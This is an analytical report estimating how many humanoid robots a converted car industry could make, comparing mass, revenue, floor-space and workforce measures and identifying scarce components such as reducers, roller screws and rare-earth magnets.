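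Neither robot has to lift crates all day, but both can tolerate less wear than that suggests. A year of continuous work is 8,760 hours, close to the 10,000-hour minimum for a good strain wave gear. No joint moves all the time, so a somewhat worse gear would do, but one that lasts 500 hours would not. XPeng's worn-out robot hands show that a weak part can quickly cost more than a worker. Simple gears could ease the shortage for hips, knees and elbows, but they are less likely to help in wrists and fingers, where there is little room.

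The strongest answer to the sceptics is that the car industry already makes precision parts in enormous numbers, though not in assembly plants. According to EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots*, manufacturers make planetary gears for robots the same way they make gears for car gearboxes, by hobbing, case hardening and hard finishing. Fraunhofer IWU describes a fast, continuous grinding method that now works with small tools, so it can reach into awkward parts. Some power steering systems contain planetary roller screws, and carmakers increasingly use them in electric brakes. The International Federation of Robotics' *Pioneering robotic Approach for Complex Assembly Process* describes how Schaeffler, a German car supplier, has started to use robot arms to assemble planetary gearboxes for electric vehicles.

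Some suppliers are already moving into humanoids. McKinsey describes one large car and industrial supplier that agreed three actuator partnerships within five months and went from no presence in humanoids to a leading position in under two years. Bosch is working with the German robot maker Neura on components and motors. The skills transfer, but building a high-volume line is much harder than signing a partnership.

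By a rough calculation, gearbox plants could supply planetary reducers for 20 to 40 million robots a year if they could make one robot gear for every car gear. About 60 million cars built each year still have a combustion engine, and their gearboxes contain perhaps 20 gears each, or 1.2 billion in total. The six planetary reducers in Denain and Rivière's humanoid would contain 30 gears if each has a single stage, and about 60 if each has two. The estimate is generous because robot gears are smaller and finer, and the plants would still not supply strain wave gears or screws. But electric cars need far fewer gears, so some gear-cutting machines will fall idle anyway, and these are closer to what robot makers lack than anything in an empty assembly plant.

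## Robots per car by mass, value and floor space

To estimate robot capacity from car capacity, a forecaster needs to know how many robots a year a plant gains for each car a year it gives up. This robots-per-car figure depends on what the forecaster expects to stay the same when the plant changes product. Shulman and Todd assume the plant will handle the same weight of material. One could just as well assume the same revenue, floor space or number of workers, and each assumption gives a different answer.

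The table uses the same 90 million cars a year and assumes that each car weighs 1,500 kg, sells for USD 35,000, contains 30,000 pieces and takes 30 hours of work to build. It assumes that a robot weighs 80 kg. The floor-space and workforce rows use the design of RoboFab, Agility's factory in Oregon, and assume that 500 people there make 6,000 robots a year.

| What stays the same | Sum for one car | Robots per car | Robots a year from 90 million cars |
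|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, with no loss | 1,500 kg ÷ 80 kg | 19 | 1,690 million |
| Mass, at Todd's 50% efficiency | 18.75 × 0.5 | 9 | 840 million |
| Revenue, robot at USD 2,000 | 35,000 ÷ 2,000 | 17.5 | 1,575 million |
| Revenue, robot at USD 10,000 | 35,000 ÷ 10,000 | 3.5 | 315 million |
| Revenue, robot at USD 25,000 | 35,000 ÷ 25,000 | 1.4 | 126 million |
| Number of pieces | 30,000 ÷ at least 10,000 | at most 3 | at most 270 million |
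| Floor space | 0.09 robots ÷ 0.1 cars per sq ft | 0.9 | 81 million |
| Workforce | 30 hours ÷ 167 hours | 0.18 | 16 million |
| Tesla's goal for Fremont | 1,000,000 robots ÷ 100,000 cars | 10 | 900 million |

The highest figure is about 100 times the lowest. The assumed number of cars matters much less. Using the 78.7 million cars made in 2025, or the 150 million that the world's plants could make on paper, changes each row by less than a factor of two. Using OICA's count of 96.4 million vehicles raises each row by 7%.

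### Same weight

Weight is a reasonable guide to how much a plant's docks and cranes have to move, and how much metal and plastic suppliers have to send. A billion robots of 80 kg would weigh 80 million tonnes, about 60% of the weight of 90 million cars. The world would need more aluminium and less steel, but it already produces enough material in total.

A kilogram of robot takes more work to build than a kilogram of car because it has more parts. A car has 30,000 parts, or about 20 per kilogram. Optimus has 10,000 unique parts, so it has at least 137 parts per kilogram, about seven times as many as a car.

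A plant that fitted the same number of pieces as before would therefore make at most three robots in place of each car. It would make only one if Optimus used each part three times on average. Todd's formula gives three robots per car if the efficiency is 16% instead of 50%, and one if it is about 5%.

The number of pieces is a better measure of assembly work than weight is, but a poor measure of the work of making the parts. A bolt and a finger gear each count as one piece, although the gear takes far longer to make. The count also includes many car pieces that suppliers fit together before delivering them to the assembly plant.

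The table doesn't compare cars and robots by number of motors because no reliable world average seems to exist for the small motors in cars. The result also depends on which of a car's motors are comparable to a robot's actuators. If only drive motors count, a battery car is equivalent to less than a tenth of the 2022 Optimus, which has 40 actuators. If the motors in the windows, seats and pumps count too, a well-equipped car might be equivalent to about one robot.

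### Tesla's goal and the weight of its cars

Tesla's ten robots per car is close to the nine that Todd, a blogger, reached with a short calculation. The match can look like evidence for the estimate because Tesla is actually building a robot line.

The first difficulty is that Todd's figure of nine robots per car is for an average car, and Fremont made heavy ones. A Model S weighs about 2.1 tonnes and a Model X about 2.35 tonnes, averaging roughly 2.2 tonnes. At 73 kg per robot, one of these cars weighs the same as about 30 robots. At Todd's 50% efficiency, the line would make 15 robots in place of each car, or 1.5 million a year. Tesla's goal is a third lower, which implies an efficiency of about 33%.

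The other difficulty is which car figure to use, the 100,000 a year that Tesla listed as the line's capacity or its recent output of about 30,000:

- At 100,000 cars, the line put out 220,000 tonnes a year. A million robots would weigh 73,000 tonnes, a third as much.
- At 30,000 cars, it put out 66,000 tonnes a year. A million robots would weigh slightly more than that.

Tesla's goal therefore matches the mass estimate at an efficiency of either 33% or 110%, depending on whether one starts from capacity or output. Almost any goal would have matched. A goal of half a million robots a year would have implied an efficiency of 17% of the line's capacity by weight, and a goal of two million would have implied 66%. Either would have seemed reasonable because nobody has measured the true efficiency, so the match does not support Tesla's goal or the mass estimate.

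The two figures may not be independent, either, because Musk and Todd could both have started from the idea that a robot is small and light compared with a car. A million is also a round number, and Tesla chose the size of the robot line when it cleared the floor and installed new equipment. It could have planned a smaller or larger line in the same space.

The only evidence of an actual production rate so far is the unconfirmed report of hundreds of robots a week. At 500 a week, the line would make 0.26 robots a year for each car in its old stated annual capacity. The same ratio across the 90 million cars the world makes each year would give 23 million robots a year. Production had barely started, so the ratio should rise a lot. It will be a better guide once Fremont has run for several months with enough parts and a finished design.

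Tesla's old line ran well below its stated capacity, and the new one may too. DigitalToday (2026) reports that Tesla built just over 610,000 Model S and X cars over 14 years of Model S production. That is about 44,000 a year, less than half the 100,000 that Tesla listed. Low demand was probably the main reason for the shortfall, since few people buy cars that expensive. If the robot line ran at the same share of its stated capacity, it would make about 440,000 robots a year.

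The 900 million in the table also mixes capacity with output. Tesla's ten robots per car is a ratio of two stated capacities, but the 90 million cars it is multiplied by is roughly what the world's plants actually make. Using the plants' stated capacity of 150 million cars instead gives a capacity of 1.5 billion robots, and actual output would probably be well below that.

### Same revenue

In principle, keeping revenue constant accounts for differences in work per kilogram, because a product's price has to cover the labour, machine time, materials and scarce parts that go into it. If buyers spent as much on robots as they now spend on cars, the robot industry could pay for about as many of these resources as the car industry does.

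Shulman told Patel that the car industry's revenue is USD 2 trillion a year, which would buy 80 million robots at USD 25,000 each, 200 million at USD 10,000 or a billion at USD 2,000. But 90 million cars at the 2024 world average price of USD 35,000 come to USD 3.15 trillion, and the IEA's figures for the supplier trade imply a similar total of up to USD 3.25 trillion. Carmakers themselves receive perhaps a tenth less, because some of the money goes to dealers and transport.

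Tesla's revenue per car is higher than the average. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue from car sales of about USD 20 billion on 486,532 deliveries, which works out to about USD 41,000 a car.

The newer revenue figure raises the results by a bit more than half. The robot's price matters far more, since cutting it from USD 25,000 to USD 2,000 multiplies the number of robots by 12.5. The USD 25,000 price is a guess based on Tesla's expectation that Optimus will cost about as much to make as the Cybercab, which sells for USD 29,990. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* also reports this expectation. The USD 2,000 price is what Todd hopes for when robots are made at very large scale.

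Price falls as output rises, so nobody can choose the price and the quantity separately. But Todd's own assumptions are enough to work out both together. The calculation starts from his 10,000 robots a year at USD 100,000 and looks for the output at which robots sold × price equals USD 3.15 trillion:

| Fall in price with each doubling | Robots a year | Price of a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 million | USD 52,500 |
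| 10% | 133 million | USD 23,600 |
| 20% (Todd's assumption) | 1.4 billion | USD 2,200 |

In the last row, for example, going from 10,000 robots to 1.4 billion takes about 17 doublings. The price falls to 0.8^17.1 (2.2%) of USD 100,000, or about USD 2,200. Multiplying that by 1.4 billion gives a little under USD 3.15 trillion because of rounding.

All three rows are within the range Todd gives for other industries. Raising the learning rate from 10% to 20% increases the result more than tenfold. It's hard to know which rate is right for humanoids, because companies have made only tens of thousands and have changed the design almost every year. The price of the cheapest four-legged robots has fallen much faster than these rates imply, by over 90% compared with Boston Dynamics' models according to Denain and Rivière. But part of that fall reflects Chinese makers selling simpler machines at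 low margins.

The remaining uncertainty is whether price is a good measure of resources. Todd expects margins of 90% or more on early robots. At a 90% margin, a robot that costs USD 10,000 to make would sell for USD 100,000, so its price would overstate the resources used to make it tenfold. Some companies may instead be selling below cost today to win customers. Production cost would be a better measure, but few robot makers publish it.

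Buyers might also spend more on robots than they now spend on cars. If a robot did a full-time job for under USD 1 an hour, as Todd expects, companies would want to spend many trillions of dollars a year on robots. Robot makers' revenue would then soon pass the car industry's, which is roughly what Shulman predicts. But more spending would not quickly turn a body shop into a gear factory. Equal revenue shows what an economy could make once its machines and workers had moved to the new product, and not how long the move takes.

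The Model S and X made at Fremont sold for about USD 100,000 each, so a full year at stated capacity would have brought in about USD 10 billion. Matching that revenue would take 400,000 robots at USD 25,000 each, well below Tesla's goal of a million. Matching the revenue from the line's recent output of 30,000 cars would take 120,000 robots.

### Same floor space

Floor space is the closest measure of what Tesla kept at Fremont, since it scrapped the car lines. Denain and Rivière put car factories at 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so making 90 million cars takes 900 million square feet. At 0.09 robots per square foot a year, their estimate for RoboFab, the same space would produce 81 million robots a year. That is 0.9 robots per car, close to the one per car in *AI 2027*.

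Both densities are uncertain. Car capacity per square foot differs by a factor of four between Tesla's Shanghai and Texas plants. The Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet and a capacity of more than 950,000 cars, or about 0.21 per square foot. The Texas plant has about 10 million square feet, and Tesla lists a combined capacity there of just over 500,000 Model Ys, Cybertrucks and Cybercabs, or 0.05 per square foot. Tesla also makes battery cells in Texas, which probably explains much of the difference. A plant would gain 0.4 robots per car at the Shanghai density and 1.8 at the Texas density.

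The number of robots a factory can make per square foot is far less certain. If RoboFab's current output is what Denain and Rivière estimate, 900 million square feet at the same density would yield only 2 to 6 million robots a year. The total would be about 130 million if RoboFab reached its own target of 10,000 a year, and 1.3 billion at the density Tesla plans for its new building in Austin. Estimates based on floor space can therefore support almost any forecast, including Todd's, until somebody runs a large humanoid factory at full speed.

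Factories for smaller products make many more units in the same area. In 2018 Samsung opened an enlarged phone plant in Noida, near Delhi, with a planned capacity of 120 million phones a year on a 35-acre site. That is about 80 phones a year per square foot of land, compared with 0.1 cars per square foot of factory floor. The comparison is rough because the phone plant has several storeys and receives most of its parts ready-made. Still, it shows that 0.09 units per square foot is not a natural limit for products much smaller than a car.

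The phone plant also suggests that the mass estimate may be too high. Its phones weigh about 200 grams each, so it makes 16 kg of phones per square foot a year, compared with 150 kg for cars. A robot plant would have to match the 150 kg to reach the full mass estimate. If it managed only 16 kg, it would make 0.2 robots of 80 kg per square foot a year, or two per car. The whole car industry would then make about 180 million robots a year.

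At 0.09 robots a year per square foot, Tesla's goal of a million robots a year at Fremont would require about 11 million square feet, more than Tesla's whole car plant in Texas. The Model S and X line probably took up about a tenth of that area, if it was typical for its capacity. The goal therefore implies about one robot a year per square foot, more than ten times what Denain and Rivière assume.

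The figure of 900 million square feet covers only assembly plants. Engine, gearbox and parts factories also have a lot of floor space, some of which could be used to make actuators. Including it would raise the floor-space estimate, but RoboFab's density also excludes the space needed to make robot parts, so the two omissions partly cancel.

### Same workforce

The workforce row gives the lowest and least reliable figure in the table, only about 16 million robots a year from carmakers' current workers. It assumes that each robot takes 167 hours to build, as RoboFab's staffing plan implies, which is more than five times the roughly 30 hours a car takes.

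RoboFab is small, and its staffing plan was written before anyone had made humanoids in volume. Denain and Rivière's staffing range implies 8 to 24 hours per robot, which would give 1.3 to 3.8 robots per car, or about 110 to 340 million a year. Those hours are probably too low, so the factories could probably make between 16 million and about 110 million robots a year at first, and more later.

Companies can hire and train more people, so the workforce figure mainly indicates how much labour a new robot factory uses compared with a car plant that engineers have been improving for decades.

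### Upper and lower bounds

The mass figure with no loss, 1.7 billion robots a year, is best treated as an upper bound for robots of about 80 kg, because factories would have to make precision machines at the same rate by mass as they now make car bodies. The revenue figure at USD 2,000 per robot is also an upper bound, unless buyers spend far more on robots than they do on cars, because the price would have to fall to one-fiftieth of Todd's starting point.

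If every car plant converts and has enough parts, the floor-space figure of 81 million robots is a lower bound for a mature industry, because engineers would surely learn to use the space better than the first factory of its kind does. Output could be lower in the first years after conversion, when lines run slowly. At RoboFab's current output, the same floor space would produce a few million robots at most.

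The revenue-based estimate of 126 million robots assumes a price of USD 25,000 each, so it is a lower bound only if Tesla is right about its costs. If humanoids that can do useful work still cost USD 100,000, the same revenue would buy about 32 million. Tesla's goal is neither a lower nor an upper bound, since it is a plan for one line that has so far made very few robots.

For a mature industry, the most believable estimates are based on the work that goes into a robot rather than its weight. The number of pieces gives one to three robots per car, the phone plant's tonnage gives two, and prices between USD 10,000 and 25,000 give 1.4 to 3.5. These estimates are crude, but together they suggest that a fully converted car industry could make something like 100 to 300 million robots a year. The mass estimate is therefore probably several times too high, though some of its critics claim a larger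 error.

The choice of measure hardly affects the estimates for 2030. Making 10 million robots a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, would take the capacity of about 11 million cars at 0.9 robots per car. The world's plants already have about six times that much unused capacity, or about 70 million cars a year. At three robots per car, the same output would take 3.3 million cars of capacity, less than the surplus BCG finds in Europe alone.

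## The components that would run short

Measured by floor space, the car industry's unused capacity could hold assembly lines for several times 10 million humanoids a year, but robot makers would find it much harder to buy 10 million sets of joints. To estimate how much harder, Denain and Rivière calculate a component ceiling, which is the number of robots a year that today's world output of a part could supply if all of it went to robots.

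Factories make about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and the robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six. That is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as companies made in 2025. Making a billion robots a year would take 2,000 times today's output of planetary reducers.

The last three columns of the table give that multiple for a million robots a year (Tesla's goal for Fremont), 80 million (the floor-space estimate for all the world's car plants) and a billion (the mass estimate).

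| Part | Units per robot | World output a year | Ceiling, humanoids a year | For 1 million | For 80 million | For 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 6 | 3 million | 500,000 | 2× | 160× | 2,000× |
| Cycloidal reducers | 4 | 2 million | 500,000 | 2× | 160× | 2,000× |
| Strain wave reducers | 12 | 12 million | 1 million | 1× | 80× | 1,000× |
| Torque sensors | – | – | 1.25 million | 0.8× | 64× | 800× |
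| High-resolution encoders | – | – | 1.25 million | 0.8× | 64× | 800× |
| Planetary roller screws | – | – | 1.5 million | 0.7× | 53× | 670× |
| Ball screws, lead screws (each) | – | – | 2.5 million | 0.4× | 32× | 400× |
| Motion controllers | – | – | 3.75 million | 0.3× | 21× | 270× |
| Servo motors | 22 | 100 million | 4.5 million | 0.2× | 18× | 220× |

A dash marks parts for which Denain and Rivière's report gives only the ceiling. The servo motor counts are an inference. One motor for each of the robot's 22 reducers, multiplied by the ceiling, comes to almost exactly 100 million.

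The ceilings are too high in one respect, because other industries also need these parts. A conventional robot arm usually has six joints with a reducer in each, so the 570,000 arms sold each year use more than 3 million reducers, about a fifth of world output. But the ceilings may also be too low. Denain and Rivière warn that public data on many of these parts is scarce and that their output figures are probably lower bounds.

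Cameras, bearings, wiring and the motion sensors also found in phones don't appear in the table because factories already make them in huge numbers. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

### Which parts are really the tightest

Humanoid makers are far below these limits today. The 16,000 robots of 2025 needed about 96,000 planetary reducers at six each, or 3% of world output. Calypso Research estimates in *Humanoid Robotics*, a newsletter analysis, that even if manufacturers do well in the next few years, they will use only about 40% of the world's strain wave reducer capacity. That would be about 400,000 humanoids a year by Denain and Rivière's count. Calypso expects output to be limited at first by how many robots companies can build and sell, and later by parts.

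McKinsey ranks the risks differently from Denain and Rivière. In the table, planetary and cycloidal reducers run out first, and the ceiling for strain wave reducers is twice as high. McKinsey is more worried about strain wave reducers, because only a few manufacturers make them and each new line needs special tooling, measuring equipment and a long approval process. It thinks factories can scale up cycloidal reducers more easily. Both rankings can be right, since Denain and Rivière count what factories make now and McKinsey judges how fast they could make more. A low ceiling matters less if suppliers can expand quickly, so strain wave reducers may prove scarcer than the table suggests.

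Roller screws are probably also scarcer than the table suggests. Makers of aircraft, presses and machine tools buy most of the world's roller screws, and few of those screws would fit a robot's leg. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032*, a summary from a seller of market reports, puts 2025 production for humanoids at about 15,710 screws worth USD 23 million, or almost USD 1,500 each. That is about one screw per humanoid built that year. Robots with screws in their legs need several, so most of the 2025 robots must have had none.

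The price is roughly consistent with other estimates. Humanoid.guide (2026), an industry trade guide, puts roller screws at about 20% of a robot's parts cost. With McKinsey's range of USD 30,000 to 150,000 for all the parts, that is USD 6,000 to 30,000 per robot, which would buy 4 to 20 screws at this price. Humanoid.guide also expects thread grinding to be the tightest limit on capacity through 2027 and 2028, when Tesla wants to reach a million robots a year.

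### What dexterous hands add

These ceilings are for a robot with simple hands. Tesla's description of the Optimus hand is consistent with about 25 actuators, half of what Denain and Rivière give. According to The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*, Tesla says the hand has 22 degrees of freedom, with three more in the forearm, and that all the hand's actuators are in the forearm. TeslaMagz also reads a Tesla patent application as describing 25 actuators in each arm, or 50 for the pair. McKinsey counts 50 in the two hands together as well, plus 28 in the body.

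Even if a pair of hands had only 50 actuators, giving each its own reducer would more than triple the number of reducers in a robot. If the hands used only strain wave reducers, each robot would need 62 of that type, and the ceiling would fall from 1 million robots a year to about 190,000. If they used precision planetary reducers instead, each robot would need 56 of that type, and the ceiling would fall to about 54,000.

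Neither calculation describes a real hand very well, because finger gears are so small that suppliers would have to set up new lines for them anyway, and because Tesla's hand works by pulling cables. The patents in Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus V3 hand and arm details revealed in new patents* show heavy actuators in the forearm, with cables running to the fingers like tendons. The forearm has more room, so the motors and gears can be larger and easier to make, but each actuator still needs a small screw or spool to turn the motor's rotation into a pull.

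Making a million robots a year with such hands would take 50 million hand actuators, nearly twice the 28 million in their bodies. Tesla is already having trouble at a small fraction of that rate. In 2025 The Information reported that some nearly finished Optimus robots were unused because they had no hands or lower forearms. A year later, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that hands, automated equipment and suppliers were still causing problems. The hands and forearms contain more than 100 screws and small parts, many of which workers have to fit by hand, according to TecnoAndroid's *Tesla Optimus, la produzione di massa inciampa sulle mani*.

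Companies could avoid much of this by first selling robots with simple grippers to warehouses and light factories. Denain and Rivière point out that good software can make up for simple hardware. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers. But such robots could not do all the work that would justify making a billion a year.

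### Batteries, lithium, magnets and memory

A billion robots would also need a lot of materials and electronics that other industries already buy. The table compares the robots' needs with current world output. The battery comparison is based on Denain and Rivière's figure of 2 billion kWh of output a year and a 2.3 kWh pack in each robot, as in the 2022 Optimus.

| Input | Per robot | World output a year | For 1 million | For 80 million | For 1 billion |
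|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery cells | 2.3 kWh | 2 billion kWh | 0.1% | 9% | 1.2× |
| Lithium | 0.3 kg | 250,000 tonnes | 0.1% | 10% | 1.2× |
| Rare-earth magnets | 3 kg | 250,000 tonnes | 1% | 1× | 12× |
| Working memory, at Micron's figure | 200 GB | 45 billion GB | 0.4% | 36% | 4.4× |
| Working memory, at Tesla's figure | 96 GB | 45 billion GB | 0.2% | 17% | 2.1× |

The lithium and magnet rows use round estimates of world output and typical engineering values of about 130 grams of lithium per kWh and about 100 grams of magnet in each of 28 body motors, plus a little for the hands. Both rows could be wrong by a factor of two.

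**Lithium.** Making a billion robots like Optimus a year would take about 1.25 times the world's current lithium production. In the forum discussion of his post, Todd passed on a suggestion that it would take ten times current production. That would be 2.5 million tonnes, or 2.5 kg per robot, enough for a battery of about 19 kWh. Such a battery would weigh more than 100 kg, which is more than the whole robot weighs.

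Replacement batteries could close part of the gap. A robot that walked briskly day and night at 500 watts would use 12 kWh a day, which is more than five full charges of its pack, or about 1,900 a year. Many lithium cells wear out after a few thousand charges or fewer, so in the worst case every robot would need a new pack each year. Todd's fleet of 3 billion robots would then use 6.9 billion kWh of cells a year, about 3.5 times present output but still well short of ten times. Actual demand would be lower, because robots would spend much of their time standing still or working slowly, and some types of cell last much longer.

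Batteries are even less of an obstacle for Tesla's first million robots, although the company says a shortage of packs limits its car output. A million Optimus packs would hold 2.3 million kWh. The Model S and X had packs of about 100 kWh, so the 30,000 or so Fremont made each year used about 3 million kWh. Tesla freed enough cells for its million robots when it stopped making those cars.

**Magnets.** The motors in a humanoid's joints need strong magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, because weaker ones would make the motors bigger and heavier. Making 80 million robots a year would use about as many of these magnets as the world makes now. Converting car plants would free only a small share of the magnets needed. An electric car's drive motor typically contains 1 to 2 kg, while the nine robots that Todd expects in place of each car would need 27 kg.

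China does about 90% of the world's magnet processing and refining and about 69% of its rare-earth mining, according to McKinsey. It recently changed its export licensing rules, and Musk has said that magnet supply affected Optimus production. A robot maker outside China could therefore run short of magnets well before there is a global shortage. Denain and Rivière's published ceilings leave out magnets, probably their most important omission.

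**Memory and chips.** A robot that runs its AI on board needs a fast processor and a lot of working memory (DRAM). Micron, an American memory maker, expects each humanoid to need more than 200 GB of DRAM, according to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026). Micron sells memory, so it has an interest in a high figure. The same article cites an estimate by a user of the social network X that the world makes about 45 billion GB of DRAM a year, and that figure is about the right size.

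In October 2026 Musk cut the planned memory of AI5, the chip for the next Optimus, from 144 GB to 72 GB, then raised it to 96 GB because Tesla would have been the only customer for the smallest version of that memory. BuzzArena's *Tesla veut faire d’Optimus un robot produit en masse* quotes him as calling the cut the only way to get enough volume for Optimus. He expects little effect on performance, because memory speed matters more than size and Tesla left the speed unchanged. Micron expects the memory shortage to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

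A million robots at 96 GB each would use only about 0.2% of the world's DRAM, but Tesla has to compete for that memory with data centres and phone makers, and new memory plants take years to build. Tesla has decided to keep its AI5 chip for Optimus and leave its cars on the older AI4, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). Volume production of AI5 should start in 2027.

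The processors would be harder to supply for a billion robots. Manufacturers sell roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year, each with one main chip. If a robot's chip had four times the area of a phone's, a billion robots would need as much silicon as 4 billion phones. Carmakers could contribute very little, since they buy their chips from the same factories as everyone else.

### What car suppliers could add

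The car industry could help most with gears. The earlier rough estimate was that gearbox plants could make planetary reducers for 20 to 40 million robots a year if they made one robot gear for every car gear. That is 40 to 80 times the present ceiling but still too few for 80 million robots, and it includes no strain wave reducers.

Other car suppliers have relevant skills. According to Humanoid.guide, die casting, precision bearings and metal finishing carry over to humanoids "almost without adaptation". The market research firm TrendForce expects China's electric-car suppliers to provide much of a robot's motion and power hardware (*Development of China's Humanoid Robot Industry*, 2026). But it finds that making parts small enough for a robot is significantly harder than making parts to automotive standards.

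This work is still at an early stage. Hyundai Mobis planned to start making prototype actuators for the Atlas humanoid in November 2026, according to 함 (2026), in *2028년 미국 공장에 투입되는 아틀라스... 현대모비스가 ‘움직임’ 책임진다*. Hyundai has confirmed that the 30,000 robots a year planned for its American factory include other Boston Dynamics robots as well as Atlas, according to 이 (2026), in *현대차그룹, 2028년 美서 로봇 연 3만대 생산…아틀라스 外 제품도 만든다*. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026) reports that Hyundai intends to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia plants over the next few years.

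Even if all 30,000 robots were humanoids with 28 body actuators each, as in Optimus, Mobis would have to make only 840,000 actuators a year. That is about 5% of the 17 million precision reducers the world already makes. It would be a large order for one supplier but would add little to the world's capacity.

The German supplier Schaeffler has gone further in signing up customers. It has a five-year agreement to supply more than half the actuators for Humanoid, a British robot maker, according to Banyan Hill's *Elon Musk's 10 Million Robot Problem*, an investment newsletter. Schaeffler is probably the unnamed supplier that McKinsey describes as having three such partnerships, since Humanoid is one of the partners. McKinsey says this supplier is helping to develop new strain wave actuators, which gearbox plants could not provide. Schaeffler expects new sectors, including humanoids, to bring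 in up to 10% of its sales, but only by 2035.

Other suppliers have started smaller projects. Magna, a Canadian company that also assembles whole cars for other brands, has bought a stake in the robot developer Sanctuary AI. Bosch's investment arm has formed a joint venture with Galbot, a Chinese humanoid maker. These deals give car suppliers experience with humanoids but add no capacity until somebody orders machines for a production line.

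According to McKinsey, most robot makers can't promise suppliers enough steady orders to justify such lines while their designs keep changing. Tesla is one of the few customers that could. Its staff visited Chinese makers of joint motors and precision parts in September 2026, and several of those companies reportedly already have purchase orders, according to BuzzArena. A demand shock would remove this obstacle because suppliers would have more orders than they could fill.

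### How fast suppliers could expand

Under current plans, reducer makers' output should at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière's higher estimates depend on a 10- to 30-fold increase after a demand shock.

Growing tenfold in three years means multiplying output by about 2.2 every year, and growing thirtyfold means multiplying it by 3.1. Some of the historical cases in their report suggest that this is possible but far from certain:

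- American synthetic rubber output grew about 4.7-fold a year during the Second World War. It started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with large amounts of government money.
- American and European production of artillery shells grew only about 1.7-fold a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Three years at that rate would give a fivefold increase.

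Artillery shells are the closer comparison in some ways, because factories machine them from steel and the makers had to order more machine tools. But Western governments bought shells slowly and on uncertain contracts, whereas robot buyers in this scenario would pay almost any price. Chinese reducer makers are also close to their suppliers and customers, and Denain and Rivière think this lets them improve much faster than their Japanese rivals.

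Even after a 30-fold increase, the top of the range, planetary reducer output would fall short of the higher estimates. It would have to grow another 5-fold to supply 80 million robots a year and another 67-fold to supply a billion. If it doubled every year after 2030, it would reach the first level in about 2033 and the second in about 2037. Faster growth would need more gear-cutting and grinding machines, so their makers would have to expand too.

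### Robots that need fewer scarce parts

Robot makers can also change the design. The ceilings assume one parts list, and makers would have a strong reason to revise it if reducers cost ten times as much.

The simplest change is to replace the legs with wheels. A wheeled robot has no hips, knees or ankles, so it needs roughly a dozen fewer actuators, including the ones that carry the heaviest loads. Planetary reducers and roller screws mostly go into those joints. Wheels can't climb stairs or step over rubble, but most factory and warehouse floors are flat.

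Robots with legs can do without roller screws if they use rotary joints throughout, but their legs then lift less or their motors run hotter. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* describes rotary actuators with low gear ratios as suited to arms, shoulders and most of the torso, and motors with roller screws as suited to knees and ankles that carry heavy loads. Some rotary joints with low gear ratios also need no separate torque sensor, because their electronics can estimate force from the motor current, but designers can't leave the sensors out of screw actuators.

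Strain wave reducers have possible substitutes too. Khgears, which makes precision gearboxes, says its new design is nearly 95% efficient, compared with less than 80% for strain wave reducers, according to DIGITIMES's *Humanoid robot mass production hits a thermal wall*. If a motor puts 100 watts into the joint, the new gearbox would waste about 5 watts as heat instead of more than 20, which matters in a sealed arm with no fan. But the efficiency figure is the company's own, and Khgears didn't expect to send samples to a customer until the third quarter of 2026.

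A robot could instead use planetary reducers in every joint, as the AGILOped research robot does. This would avoid the parts that gearbox plants can't make, including strain wave reducers, but it would use more gears. A robot with 22 planetary reducers of five to ten gears each would need 110 to 220 gears. The 1.2 billion gears that go into car gearboxes each year would then be enough for about 5 to 11 million robots, instead of 20 to 40 million. That is close to the number Denain and Rivière think is plausible for 2030.

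Magnets are harder to replace. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, from the patent-analysis newsletter Evidence Engineering, finds that the appliance makers Gree, LG and Midea hold most of the patents on motors without rare earths. Such motors work well in washing machines and air conditioners, where a little extra weight does no harm. In a robot's arm, a heavier elbow motor gives the shoulder more to lift, so the shoulder needs a bigger motor too. Designers could put the heavier motors in the torso or in a wheeled base and keep the rare-earth ones for the limbs.

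## How fast and how fully the car industry could be converted

Even if suppliers made enough reducers, robot makers would still have to refit car plants or build new factories to assemble the robots. Refitting saves the most time in Europe and the United States, but most idle car plants are in Asia. China, which has the most idle plants, can build a new factory about as fast as it could refit an old one.

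### The time a refit saves

Denain and Rivière estimate that an American carmaker can re-equip a whole assembly plant in 6 to 10 months. They estimate that a new factory takes two years or more to build in the West, but usually 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 if money is no object. Tesla took 8 months to go from breaking ground in Shanghai to producing its first trial cars there. A Chinese robot maker would therefore save little or no time by converting an old plant.

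Their example of a fast refit is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they say went from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Ford had not finished the conversion when they published in April 2026, so their figure was probably the planned length of the shutdown, which MotorBiscuit gave as up to 10 months. Ford emptied the building in late 2025. In August 2026, *Ford's $2 billion Louisville plant overhaul on track* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that the work was still under way and that Ford expected to build its first prototype trucks there in early 2027. *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck* (Kothari, 2026) reported the same month that Ford had retooled the plant in under a year, but an update added an hour later amended Ford's first account.

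Even on schedule, Ford will take more than a year to get from an empty hall to a prototype. When Ford announced the truck in August 2025, it said the truck would be out within 18 months, according to Michigan Public's *Ford says it will roll out a cheaper electric pickup truck* (2025). Louisville may be slow for a refit because Ford is also replacing the assembly line with a new layout, but a company converting a car plant to make robots would have to do that too. Tesla's gap of under six months at Fremont is the faster precedent, though Tesla had prepared for years and was starting at very low output.

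If a Western refit takes about 14 months and a new plant takes 24, conversion saves 10 months. A company whose output doubles every nine months would produce about twice as much at any given date if it started 10 months earlier. This is a useful one-time gain, but it doesn't make later growth any faster.

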